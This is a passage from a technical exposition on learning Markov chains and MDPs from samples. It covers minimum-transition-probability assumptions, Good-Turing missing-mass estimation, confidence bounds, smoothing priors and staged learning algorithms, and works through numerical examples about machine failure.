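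For a robot that has to fetch something, a limit on the distance can be a sensible preference, since a success that comes too late may be worthless. A limit is harder to justify for failures, because the operator cannot choose how soon her machines will fail. If a machine fails suddenly once in 5,000 hours and has no other way to fail, the distance to failure is 5,000, and she would need to know this before treating a clean record as evidence of safety.

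Palasamudram and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the 2024 proposal, are less optimistic about what users know. They describe the expected distance, the minimum transition probability and the mixing time as internal parameters of the MDP that are typically unknown.

#### Which quantity is easier to know

The floor and the time-based quantities can differ enormously for the same system:

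| System | Minimum transition probability | Expected conditional distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rare exit with p = 0.000001, half of exits good | 0.0000005 | 500,000 steps |
| Chain of ten states; each step advances with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the start | 0.1 | about 1.1 billion steps |
| Ten-step route with a harmless one-step detour that occurs once in a trillion runs | 0.000000000001 | 10 steps |

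The chain follows a construction by Svoboda and colleagues, who use it to show that the distance can grow exponentially with the number of states. The chain's floor is high, so a learner can quickly find all the successors of any state it can sample at will, but reaching the target takes an extremely long time. In the detour example, the floor can be no higher than the probability of a transition that makes no difference to the result, although that transition hardly affects the distance.

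An engineer can estimate the minimum transition probability one component at a time, because it concerns single transitions. Mixing time, recurrence time and expected conditional distance depend on how all the transition probabilities combine, and usually on the policy too. Calculating any of them requires knowing much of the model that the learner is trying to find. They are easier to know than the minimum when people know from experience how long the whole task takes. For example, a lift company may know that nearly every trip ends within three minutes but not know the probability of any particular fault.

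## Leaving the possible outcomes open: missing-mass estimates and priors

A modeller who knows neither a minimum transition probability nor the transition graph can still estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all next states that have not yet appeared, or start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible models that expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. Both methods work well for predicting the next step. Missing-mass estimates do not settle predictions over an unlimited number of steps, whereas the choice of prior can settle them before any data arrive.

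### Counting the outcomes seen once

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples n. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after he and Alan Turing worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Suppose the operator's workshop has replaced one part in each of 200 repairs, and 14 kinds of part appear in the records exactly once. The estimated probability that the next repair needs a kind of part never replaced before is 14/200, or 7%.

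Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the Good-Turing estimate by treating each sample in turn as if it were the next to arrive. That sample would be new exactly when its outcome occurs nowhere else in the data. The estimate is the share of samples for which this is true.

The algebra is short. An outcome with probability p appears exactly once in n samples with probability np(1 − p)^(n − 1). Adding this up over all outcomes gives the expected number of outcomes seen once, and dividing by n leaves

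sum of p(1 − p)^(n − 1).

The estimate divides the number of outcomes seen exactly once by the number of samples, n. Its average equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 samples. Since one more sample cannot raise the missing mass, the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. In 1,000 throws of a fair 300-sided die, an average of 35.6 faces appear exactly once, so the average estimate is 0.0356, while the average missing mass is 0.0355. Computing the estimate from the throws requires neither the number of faces nor their probabilities.

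An estimate that is right on average over many logs can still be wrong for every individual log, and the operator has only one. In that log, both outcomes of a normal hour occurred many times, so the estimate is 0. Suppose sudden failures happen once in 5,000 hours. A log of 1,000 hours then has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate is 0 but the missing mass is 0.0002. It has a 16% chance of containing exactly one, in which case the estimate is 0.001 but the missing mass is 0. These errors cancel over many logs.

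*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that, for a large number of samples n, the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.25/n. After 1,000 samples, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.025 and 0.016. Errors this size are small enough to decide whether a survey has found most of the species in a forest, but far too large to detect a failure rate of 0.0002.

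### Confidence limits that never reach zero

To get a guarantee, the modeller needs a confidence limit. McAllester and Schapire proved one in 2000, which Rajaraman and colleagues quote. With probability above 1 − delta, the difference between the Good-Turing estimate and the missing mass is at most

2/n + √(2·ln(3/delta)/n) · (1 + 2·ln(3n/delta)).

The constants are so large that, with delta = 0.05, the expression exceeds 1 until n reaches about 5,760, so it excludes nothing for smaller samples. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) derives a limit that is much tighter when the sample contains few distinct outcomes. This limit also requires no assumption about the distribution.

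Suppose every sample shows the same outcome, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0. The upper limits on the missing mass at 95% confidence are:

| Samples | McAllester and Schapire | Favaro and Naulet | Lowest limit any method can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none below 1 | 0.16 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.017 | 0.00030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.00021 | 0.0000030 |

The last column is the exact limit for a single zero count, 1 − delta^(1/n). No valid method can report a lower figure, because the missing mass may be a single unseen outcome. An outcome whose probability is below the limit stays unseen in n samples with probability above delta, so a method that reported a lower figure would be wrong too often.

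Better statistics can thus move the limit from the value in the second column towards the value in the last, but not past it. The limit stays positive no matter how many samples the modeller collects or how often each known outcome appears.

Favaro and Naulet also show that for any estimator of the missing mass and any fixed number of samples, some distributions almost always make the error larger than, say, 99% of the true value. If the missing mass is one in a billion, an estimate of 0.0001 may be very close in absolute terms. But over an unlimited number of steps, the operator needs to distinguish one in a billion from zero, and a small absolute error doesn't ensure that they can. Favaro and Naulet's guarantees on the relative error require assumptions about how the probabilities of ever rarer outcomes decline. Such assumptions suit databases of DNA profiles, their main application, better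 than a machine with three possible next states.

### The worst case when the number of outcomes is known

Suppose the modeller does know that at most k outcomes are possible. An outcome with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass, and this is at most p·e^(−np). With t = np, the contribution becomes t·e^(−t)/n. The largest value of t·e^(−t) is 1/e, at t = 1. Adding up the k outcomes gives

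expected missing mass ≤ k/(e·n), or about 0.37k/n.

Rajaraman and colleagues use the same inequality for t·e^(−t) in their error analysis. The bound is nearly exact when n is at least k. A distribution comes close to it if k − 1 outcomes have probability 1/n each and the last outcome has the rest. Rarer outcomes would hold less probability, and more common ones would be more likely to appear in the sample. The worst distribution changes as the sample grows, because the outcomes that contribute most to the missing mass are always those with probability about 1/n.

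A minimum transition probability removes these outcomes once n is well above 1/p_min, and the expected missing mass is then at most (1 − p_min)^n. A minimum of 0.01 also implies that at most 100 outcomes are possible, so the two bounds are easy to compare:

| Samples | At most 100 outcomes, no minimum | Minimum probability of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.000043 |
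| 10,000 | 0.0037 | about 2 × 10^(−44) |

With 100 samples, the minimum makes no difference. Beyond that, taking ten times as many samples lowers the first bound by a factor of ten, while the second bound falls exponentially with the number of samples.

### Samples from a single run

All these results require independent samples. The states a system visits during one run are not independent, and the Good-Turing estimate can fail badly on them. Pananjady and colleagues illustrate this with a "sticky" chain, which usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to a random one.

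Suppose such a chain has a million states and jumps with probability 0.01 at each step. A run of 100,000 steps visits about 1,000 states, so the unvisited states hold 99.9% of the long-run probability. But the chain stays in a state for about 100 steps on average, so it visits hardly any state exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the unvisited probability is only about 0.01%. More data of the same kind would not reliably correct the estimate, which stays far from the truth if the number of states is large enough relative to the length of the run.

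The proposed remedy is the windowed Good-Turing estimator, or WingIt. Its estimate is the share of steps whose state does not occur anywhere outside a window of nearby steps. In the example, a window extending 1,000 steps in each direction covers nearly every stay in full, and the estimate is about 0.999. A window containing only the step itself gives the ordinary Good-Turing estimate. The computation takes two passes through the data, because it needs to store only the first and last time each state occurred.

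The window has to be long enough for the chain to forget where it was, so its length depends on the mixing time T. With a suitable window, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

(T/n) · ln(n/T).

This rate does not depend on the number of states, and no estimator can improve on it by more than the logarithmic factor for all chains with mixing time T. A run of n steps therefore gives roughly as much information as n/T independent samples.

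The modeller usually doesn't know T. Pananjady and colleagues also try choosing the window from the data, but their theorem doesn't cover this method. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a confidence interval for the mixing time from one run, with a width that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The method applies to ergodic, reversible chains. An ergodic chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. A reversible chain makes each transition as often as the opposite one in the long run.

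Assuming that the chain is ergodic presupposes an answer to the operator's question of which states can be reached. In an ergodic chain, no proper subset of the states is closed, so the chain eventually visits every state and a permanent failure state cannot exist. Even under this assumption, rare states make estimation difficult. Hsu and colleagues prove that if a state may hold as little as a fraction q of the long-run probability, a run of 1/(4q) steps can be too short to estimate the relevant mixing speed, even with only two states. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, find that the run length needed to learn an ergodic chain necessarily depends on its mixing speed and on the long-run probability of its rarest state.

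#### Unseen states and unseen transitions

WingIt estimates the probability of states that the run has never visited, so it does not count unseen transitions between visited states. The operator has seen both normal and failed machines, so a sudden failure would add nothing to this kind of missing mass.

She can avoid the problem by sorting the log by state. Each time a machine is in the normal state, its next state is drawn from the same distribution, regardless of what happened earlier. The next states after her first 1,000 normal hours are therefore independent samples, so the ordinary Good-Turing estimate and its confidence limits apply. For a run that visits many states only once or twice, she could instead apply WingIt to consecutive pairs of states. In an ergodic chain, this would estimate how often the system will take a transition missing from the log.

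Sorting the samples by state leaves some states with very few. Hao and colleagues distinguish predicting the next state of a run from estimating the whole transition matrix. For prediction with a fixed number of states, the worst-case error falls towards zero roughly as (log log n)/n, even if transition probabilities may be arbitrarily small. The learner is unlikely to have to predict from a state that the run almost never visits.

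The error for the whole transition matrix counts rare states as much as common ones, and for any given number of steps, some chain has a state rare enough to go unvisited. The worst-case error that Hao and colleagues found for the matrix therefore stays at log k however long the run is.

Useful guarantees are possible again if every entry of the matrix has a minimum probability, so that no transition is impossible. This assumption is much stronger than p_min, which allows zeros, and it again excludes closed sets. With k states, n steps and a minimum of c, the Kullback-Leibler error for the worst state is at most about (k − 1)/(2nc) for large n. For three states, 1,000 steps and a minimum of 0.01, this bound is 0.1.

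### A confidence region for the whole distribution

Reinforcement learning algorithms often bound the error in all the next-state probabilities together. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe two well-known examples, MBIE and UCRL2, which consider, for each state-action pair, every distribution within a certain L1 distance of the observed frequencies. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

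A standard radius for this region follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the observed share of any group of outcomes exceeds the group's true probability. Apart from the empty group and the group of all outcomes, k outcomes form 2^k − 2 groups. For any one group, the excess is above t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Adding this up over the groups, setting the total equal to delta and doubling t gives

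radius = √(2·ln((2^k − 2)/delta)/n).

For the normal machine, with three possible next states, 1,000 samples and delta = 0.05, the radius is 0.098. Moving probability from one outcome to another counts twice in the sum, so the region allows the probability of a sudden failure to be as high as 0.049, compared with the exact limit of 0.003 for a zero count.

The radius requires a known list of possible next states, since k appears in the formula and the region contains only distributions over that list. The list can include impossible outcomes, so a modeller who knows the states but not which transitions are possible can list every state. This makes the region larger, because the radius grows with roughly the square root of k. With 1,000 listed states, the radius would be 1.18 for the same data, more than half of the largest possible distance. Meggendorfer and colleagues cite earlier work that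 recommends rewriting the model so that each pair has only two successors. The region then coincides with separate Hoeffding intervals.

A small radius is enough for short or discounted tasks. If two distributions have L1 distance r, draws from them can be made to agree with probability at least 1 − r/2. Replacing m with r/2 in the earlier error bounds gives Hr/2 for an H-step task and (r/2)/(1 − gamma) for a discounted one. With gamma = 0.99, an error of at most 0.1 requires a radius of 0.002, which takes about 2.4 million samples of a pair with three possible next states. That is a lot of data, but the modeller can calculate the number in advance without knowing any minimum probability.

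With no time limit, more samples do not help, because the region still allows an unseen transition to be either possible or impossible. So when the operator services every degraded machine, her bounds on the probability of ever failing remain 0 and 1.

### Smoothing a zero count

Smoothing replaces zeros with small positive estimates by adding a constant to every count. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the earliest version in the nineteenth century. In the notation for Markov chains, with N_ij transitions from state i to state j and N_i samples from state i, the smoothed estimate is

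(N_ij + beta) / (N_i + k·beta).

Beta is a positive weight. With ten possible next states, beta equal to 1 for each, and 1,000 samples, a transition that never appears in the data gets a probability of 1/1,010, or about 0.00099.

The weights act like imaginary observations made before the real ones. They correspond exactly to a Dirichlet prior, which comes from a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. If the modeller's prior for a state is the Dirichlet distribution with weight beta for each next state, the smoothed estimate is the mean of the transition probability given the data. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that this estimate is also the prediction with the smallest expected logarithmic error when the transition probabilities are drawn from that prior.

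When a transition has a count of zero, its estimated probability is almost proportional to the weight. In the example with ten next states, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers the estimate from 1/1,010 to 1/10,010. We cannot use the data to correct this choice, because they show only that the transition is probably not common.

With smoothing, the total probability given to unseen outcomes depends on how many outcomes the modeller lists. Suppose the modeller lists 1,000 possible next states, and 1,000 samples show only two of them, each many times. Smoothing with a weight of 1 gives 998/2,000 of the probability, or about half, to the 998 states that never appeared. The Good-Turing estimate for them is 0. A smaller weight avoids such an implausibly large estimate, but the modeller has to choose the weight.

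One criterion for choosing the weight is the worst-case Kullback-Leibler error. For independent samples, Hao and colleagues report that a variant with a weight of 3/4 minimizes this error. But the error measures how well the learner predicts the next observation, so a weight chosen to minimize it may be unsuitable for questions about the distant future.

### How a prior can decide the long-run answer

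Suppose the operator services every degraded machine, so that sudden failure is the only way a machine can fail. To keep the numbers from the previous example, let the normal state have ten possible next states, of which failure is the only dangerous one. If the other unseen states all lead back to normal, smoothing produces the following models after 1,000 clean hours:

| Weight | Estimated chance of sudden failure per normal hour | Average normal hours before failure | Probability of ever failing |
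|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,010 | 1,010 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/10,010 | 10,010 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1/1,000,010 | 1,000,010 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | no failure | 0 |

Any positive weight on that transition makes failure certain in the long run, so the operator's decision to smooth it determines the answer. A million or a billion failure-free hours would lengthen the average wait but leave the last column unchanged.

Smoothing every row of the matrix also adds transitions from the failed state back to normal, so broken machines in the model can start working again without repair. To keep failure permanent, the operator has to exclude those transitions by hand, using knowledge of the transition graph.

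When a system can end in either of two permanent outcomes, the prior can set the probability of each somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a machine can leave service either by failing or by shutting down safely, and neither has happened in 1,000 hours. If the prior gives both outcomes equal weight, the smoothed model gives a 50% probability of eventual failure. If it gives safe shutdown nine times the weight of failure, the probability is 10%. Further hours with neither outcome do not change these figures, because they make both exits rarer in the model but leave the ratio between them the same.

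The model of political history in Klimm (2022), *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, has this structural feature. Klimm uses yearly data from 1800 to 2018 to estimate how countries move along a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy, and examines whether history is heading towards a final state in which every country is a liberal democracy, as Francis Fukuyama suggested. The model predicts that about 46% of countries will be full democracies in the long run, and that a full democracy lasts 337 years on average before it becomes an autocracy.

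Each of the 21 possible next scores has a prior weight of 1/21, so every transition has a positive probability. Klimm notes that this guarantees a unique long-run distribution whatever the data are, which is one reason for using the prior. It also means that no form of government can be permanent in the model. If the data had contained 1,000 yearly observations of full democracies and no changes, the smoothed model would still have given a full democracy a 0.095% chance of changing each year, and every country would eventually have left the category. The data therefore influence the 46% figure but could not have raised it to 100%.

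### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the problem is this particular prior. A Dirichlet prior with positive weights assigns probability 0 to a listed transition being impossible, and no amount of data can raise that probability. Keeping the whole range of plausible probabilities instead of their average does not help, because failure is certain in the long run for every positive value in the range.

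A modeller who thinks sudden failure may be impossible should give impossibility a positive prior probability. Suppose the operator sets this probability to one half and considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely if sudden failure is possible. The average probability of n clean hours is then 1/(n + 1) if sudden failure is possible and 1 if it is impossible. After 1,000 clean hours, the probability that sudden failure is possible is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. This is also the probability that a machine will ever fail, and it keeps falling as clean hours accumulate.

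This is the answer the operator wanted, which a confidence limit cannot give her, but it depends heavily on what she believes about rare failures. A uniform prior gives only a 0.1% chance to rates below one in 1,000, so a possible failure would probably have occurred already. An engineer may instead consider each tenfold range of rates equally likely, so that a possible failure is as likely to have a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in ten and one. If the ranges extend down to one in a million, the same 1,000 hours without a failure leave a 31% chance that sudden failure is possible. Extending them down to one in a trillion raises this to 42%.

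The prior therefore contains something like a minimum probability. A prior that gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates is a proper distribution only if the rates have a lower limit above zero, and moving that limit changes the answer. A known p_min is also a prior, one that gives no probability to rates between 0 and p_min. If the operator initially considers sudden failure equally likely to be possible or impossible, and is sure that its rate is at least 0.01 if it is possible, the probability that it is possible falls to at most 0.004% after 1,000 hours without a sudden failure.

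A Bayesian can reasonably say that such a prior at least makes the assumption visible and allows for degrees of belief. But it gives a weaker kind of guarantee. A PAC guarantee holds for every system that satisfies the stated assumptions, whereas a Bayesian probability is accurate on average over systems drawn from the prior. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for Markov systems in general, though they accept such methods when the prior is known. A manufacturer with records of many comparable machines may know the prior, but an operator with a single new design usually doesn't.

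#### Smoothing with a known transition graph

Smoothing can support guarantees that do not depend on the prior if the modeller knows which transitions are possible. She adds weight only to those transitions and leaves the others at zero, so the model has the right closed sets from the start. The weights affect only the estimated rates, which data can correct.

The learner still has to find out how accurate its estimates of the transition probabilities must be. In the earlier rare-exit example, let a be the probability of moving to the good final state at each step, and b the probability of moving to the bad one. The system ends in the good state with probability a/(a + b). If the estimates of a and b are each off by as much as e, this result can be off by e/(a + b). When a + b is 0.001, the error in the result can be a thousand times as large as e.

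The learner can measure this sensitivity from the data, without assuming a minimum transition probability. It computes a lower confidence limit on a + b and keeps sampling until e divided by that limit is small enough, though how long that will take is unknown in advance.

If the graph is known, a learner can extend this kind of control to a family of reachability questions, but not to every formula of linear temporal logic at once, because long formulas can magnify any remaining error. Suppose a coin is fair and the learned model gives heads a probability of 0.501. The statement "at least 50.05% of the first ten million throws are heads" has a probability of about 0.1% for the coin and 99.9% in the model. Any smaller error has the same effect over a larger number of throws.

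Some questions need neither smoothing nor a known graph. The operator's log contains 40 episodes in which a machine became degraded, of which 36 (90%) ended in recovery and 4 in failure. In the learned model, the probability of recovering before failing is also 90%, because a model built from the unsmoothed counts of a log of complete episodes exactly reproduces the observed share of each ending.

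The operator can therefore treat each episode as a sample. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 36 recoveries in 40 episodes runs from 0.76 to 0.97, and it remains valid even if some episodes could take routes she has never seen. She needs to know only that every episode ends. That condition does not hold when the question is whether a machine will ever fail, because a machine that keeps working never completes an episode.

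## Where a minimum probability could come from, and what happens if it is wrong

Daca and colleagues call the minimum transition probability a light assumption in many realistic scenarios, and Ashok and colleagues adopt it for the same reasons. Palasamudram and colleagues say that a learner typically does not know it. Part of the disagreement comes from the systems each group considers. The first two groups test their methods on models written by people, often ones too large to analyse in full. Palasamudram and colleagues consider reinforcement learning, where the learner knows its environment only through samples.

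### Program text, reaction rates and coin tosses

Daca and colleagues name two sources for a minimum probability, the text of a model and the known rates of chemical reactions. Many of their test models are randomized protocols, which offer a third source because the protocols' designers chose the probabilities.

PRISM reads models written as short programs. Each command lists some possible next states with their probabilities, and a few lines can describe trillions of states. A user can therefore find the smallest probability by reading the commands, without constructing the state space. (If several components move in the same step, their probabilities multiply, so the smallest number in the text may not be the minimum.)

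A floor read off a model's commands is certain to hold for the model, but not for the real machine. If the operator writes a model without a command for sudden failure, its smallest probability is 0.02, and a learner that simulates the model can correctly conclude that the model never fails suddenly, though the real machine may. Someone who can read the smallest probability off the commands can usually count the successors of each state too. This puts the learner in the grey-box setting, where it does not need the floor to recognize a closed set.

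Reaction rates come closer to giving the minimum probability a physical basis. When molecules react at random, the probability that a particular reaction comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all current rates. Dividing a lower bound on the slowest rate by an upper bound on the sum therefore gives a minimum probability. The sum usually grows with the number of molecules, so the modeller also needs a limit on that number. Suppose one reaction creates a molecule once per second on average, and each existing molecule decays at the same rate. The probability that the next event is a creation is 1/2 if there is one molecule, and 1/1,000 if there are 999.

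Chemists can measure these reaction rates in separate experiments, so the resulting minimum probability applies to a real system. But it covers only the known reactions, because a side reaction that nobody has noticed has no measured rate.

A minimum probability can also come from randomness designed into a system. For example, a protocol may tell each computer to toss a fair coin to decide which one transmits first. If ten computers follow the protocol and toss in the same step, each joint outcome has probability 1/1,024, even in a real network. But the design doesn't set the probabilities of lost messages, crashes and memory errors, which can be far lower.

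The operator cannot get the machine's minimum probability from a learned simulator. If she builds the simulator from her counts, its smallest positive probability is 0.02, and it lacks every transition she never saw. A neural network with a softmax output, which turns scores into positive probabilities that sum to 1, instead gives every listed next state some probability, perhaps 10^(−12) for an absurd one.

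### Why the data cannot supply the floor

Without an outside source for the minimum probability, the operator may be tempted to take it from her log. The smallest transition frequency there is 0.02, from degraded to failed. With this minimum and a tolerance of 0.01, she could rule out sudden failure after 228 hours without one, and she has 1,000 such hours.

Almost any log would pass this procedure. Suppose the rarest observed transition of a state-action pair occurred k times in n samples, and the learner uses k/n as the minimum probability. Another transition with exactly that probability would stay unseen with probability (1 − k/n)^n, which is less than e^(−k). This is below 0.01 once every observed transition has occurred at least five times. The learner can then dismiss any unseen transition, regardless of how many samples it has or which transitions it has missed.

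The smallest frequency in the log can be higher than the true transition probability, even for transitions that were observed. For example, 4 failures in 200 steps give a frequency of 0.02, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval starts at about 0.0055. Using 0.0055 as the minimum would correct this error for the observed transition but would add no information about unseen ones.

More sophisticated estimates fail too. Suppose one model lacks a transition that a second model takes with probability q at each step from the relevant state, and the two otherwise behave identically. With probability (1 − q)^n, n samples from the second model don't include the transition and look exactly like samples from the first. For q = 0.0001 and 1,000 samples, this happens about 90% of the time.

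Now suppose a rule computes a floor from the data and guarantees that, in every model, the floor is too high with probability at most delta. Let F be the probability that it returns a floor above q in the first model. In the second model, the probability is at least (1 − q)^n · F, and there any floor above q is wrong. The guarantee therefore requires

(1 − q)^n · F ≤ delta for every q > 0.

As q approaches zero, (1 − q)^n approaches 1. So a rule that keeps its guarantee must return a floor of 0 with probability at least 1 − delta even in the first model, whose true minimum may be 0.02.

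Data can still refute a floor, but only after the rare event has happened. After one sudden failure in 1,000 hours, the upper confidence limit on its probability would be 0.0056. The operator should then reject a floor of 0.01 and every conclusion she drew from it.

### What a floor set too high does to the error

The damage from a wrong floor is easy to calculate. To rule out an exit, the learner collects n = ln(delta)/ln(1 − p_min) samples. If the exit's true probability is q, the learner overlooks it with probability

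(1 − q)^n ≈ delta^(q/p_min).

If q equals p_min, the error is delta, as advertised. If q is a tenth of p_min, the error is the tenth root of delta. With a floor of 0.01, an advertised error of 1% requires 459 samples, and an error of one in a million requires 1,375. The actual probabilities of overlooking the exit are:

| True probability of the exit | Advertised error 1% | Advertised error 0.0001% |
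|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 6.4% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 87% |

Using a stricter tolerance is an inefficient way to compensate for a floor that is too high. For an exit of probability 0.001, the learner would have to set delta to 10^(−20) to bring the actual error down to 1%. This takes about 4,600 samples, as many as the correct floor would require with delta at 0.01.

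Large systems have more transitions that the learner could miss. With 1,000 state-action pairs, a floor of 0.01 and an overall tolerance of 0.01, the learner takes 1,604 samples of each pair. Suppose ten of the pairs each have a hidden exit with probability 0.001. The learner has a 20% chance of missing any particular exit and an 89% chance of missing at least one.

If the overlooked exit is the only route to failure, the learner treats the set of states as closed and estimates that the machine never fails. A floor that is too low only requires extra samples, so anyone unsure of the right value should choose one at the low end of the plausible range.

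### How the design of the model moves the minimum

The true minimum depends on how the machine is modelled as well as on the machine itself. The operator's normal machines become degraded with probability 0.04 per hour. If she splits the degraded state into ten equally likely kinds of wear, each has probability 0.004 per hour. If she keeps one degraded state but records a step every minute, the probability per step is about 0.0007. A floor of 0.01 on this transition is correct for her original model but too high for the other two.

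Splitting the states where transitions start can have the opposite effect. Suppose 1% of normal machines have a hidden crack, and a cracked machine fails with probability 0.1 per hour. If the model has a single normal state, the hourly probability of sudden failure averages 0.001. If it has separate states for cracked and sound machines, the probability is 0.1 from the cracked state and 0 from the sound one. The operator can use this finer model only if she can detect cracks, and the transition from sound to cracked may itself be rare.

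Combining systems quickly lowers the minimum transition probability. If two independent machines each have an event with probability 0.01 per step, both events occur in the same step with probability 0.0001. With ten such machines, all ten events occur in the same step with probability 10^(−20). A minimum taken from one machine is therefore not valid for a model of all ten machines together.

If the machines are independent, the operator can avoid this by learning a model of each one and combining the models. She does not have to observe any joint transition, because each one follows from the separate graphs. This would not work if the machines shared a power supply, because a power cut can stop them all at once.

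A continuous state space may have no minimum transition probability. Suppose the state is a temperature, and the next temperature follows a normal distribution around the current one. Any exact value has probability 0, and any interval has a positive probability that can be arbitrarily small if the interval is narrow or far from the current temperature. Dividing a limited temperature range into whole degrees creates a minimum, but a finer grid would lower it. Even a coarse grid has rare transitions. If the standard deviation is one degree, the temperature rises by at least five degrees about once in 3.5 million steps.

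The formulas also assume constant probabilities. If a machine's risk of sudden failure is 0 when it is new and rises gradually to 0.01 per hour as it ages, a minimum nonzero probability of 0.01 is false while the risk is between those values. If the risk instead jumped from 0 to 0.01, the minimum would always hold, but the hours before the jump would be no evidence about the hours after it.

### A floor as a limit of resolution

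A modeller can also use a minimum probability without claiming that rarer transitions are impossible. The model must then include every transition above the minimum, but may leave out those below it. Brooks, Yu and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Using Markov Models and Statistics to Learn, Extract, Fuse, and Detect Patterns*, where they infer Markov models from raw data, such as ship tracks and the timing of network traffic, and use them to recognize patterns.

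The user chooses the resolution and an allowed error, alpha, for the test. The resolution refers to all steps of the system, so the threshold for transitions from a state s is

threshold = resolution / (long-run share of time in s).

For every state, the test checks whether an unobserved transition could still have a probability as high as the threshold. If so, the user has to collect more data.

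The threshold is higher for states that the system seldom visits. About 83% of the steps in the operator's log start in the normal state and 17% in the degraded state, so a resolution of 0.01 gives thresholds of 0.012 and 0.06. Failure from the degraded state has a probability of about 0.02, which is below that state's threshold. With alpha at 0.05, the exact formula for a zero count requires 49 steps from the degraded state. A record of that length contains no failure about 37% of the time, so the data could pass the test without including any failures.

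Brooks and colleagues use a z-test, which relies on a normal approximation that is rough when the count is zero. For a threshold of 0.01, with the variance this threshold implies, the z-test requires 268 samples at alpha = 0.05, while the exact formula requires 299. With 268 samples, the actual error is 6.8% instead of 5%. At alpha = 0.01, the z-test requires more samples than necessary, 536 instead of 459.

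This reading of the floor suits pattern recognition. Brooks and colleagues would normally treat two processes as equivalent if they differ only in very rare events, such as those that happen once a century. To compare two models, they delete every transition at or below a cutoff probability from both and rescale the rest. The distance between the models is the lowest cutoff at which a statistical test can no longer tell them apart. If the operator services every degraded machine, her models with and without a sudden failure every 5,000 hours are only 0.0002 apart, even though the machine is certain to fail eventually in the first model and never fails in the second. The method also assumes constant probabilities and an ergodic system, so it is not designed to find closed sets.

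A modeller who leaves out rare transitions has to add the bound Hm, or m/(1 − gamma) with discounting, to the error, where H is the number of steps and m covers the total probability of all transitions omitted in any one step. The threshold applies to each transition separately, so m can be several times larger than the threshold. For example, omitting five transitions from the same state, each with a probability just below 0.0001, gives an m of about 0.0005, which adds at most about 0.5 to the error over 1,000 steps. The modeller also has to allow for the chance that the test missed a transition above the threshold.

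If the number of steps is unlimited, we can make only a conditional claim, such as that the machine never fails unless a transition with probability below the threshold occurs. That claim can still be useful if engineers have a separate argument about those transitions.

### Lowering the guess at every stage

The staged method of Palasamudram and colleagues does not require a known minimum transition probability. At stage k, the learner runs a version of Ashok and colleagues' algorithm, using 1/2^k as its current guess for the minimum.

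Their first theorem guarantees near-optimal policies, given enough simulations, once the guess is at or below the true minimum. The guess gets that low at stage 7 if the true minimum is 0.01, and at stage 20 if it is one in a million.

The second theorem guarantees exactly optimal policies, with the same probability, once 1/2^k is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on this gap for probabilities that are fractions:

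gap ≥ (2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. D is the largest common denominator needed for the transition probabilities of any one state-action pair. With three states, two actions and probabilities in whole per cent, the bound is about 4 × 10^(−30), and 1/2^k falls below it only at stage 98. Most systems have a much larger gap, but the learner does not know that in advance.

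By the third theorem, the learner produces only finitely many suboptimal policies, with probability 1.

The two stage numbers appear only in the proofs. The learner cannot tell when it has reached either stage, because no finite data set can show that its guess has fallen below the true minimum. Suppose sudden failure occurs once in 5,000 hours, so that the reliable stages begin at stage 13. If the learner tested for this single exit at each stage k, using fresh samples and a tolerance of 1/2^k, it would miss the exit with probability 88% at stage 7, 24% at stage 10 and 0.1% at stage 12. If failure occurred once in a million hours, the probability at stage 10 would still be 99%. A policy that has stayed the same for ten stages may therefore be wrong.

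#### What the experiments test

Palasamudram and colleagues ran the method on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. Six of the results:

| Benchmark | States | Transitions seen | Best possible probability | Probability achieved | Stage when policy settled | Samples until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 71.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 35.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
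| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 92.5% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Pacman | 498 | 48.4% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 12.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

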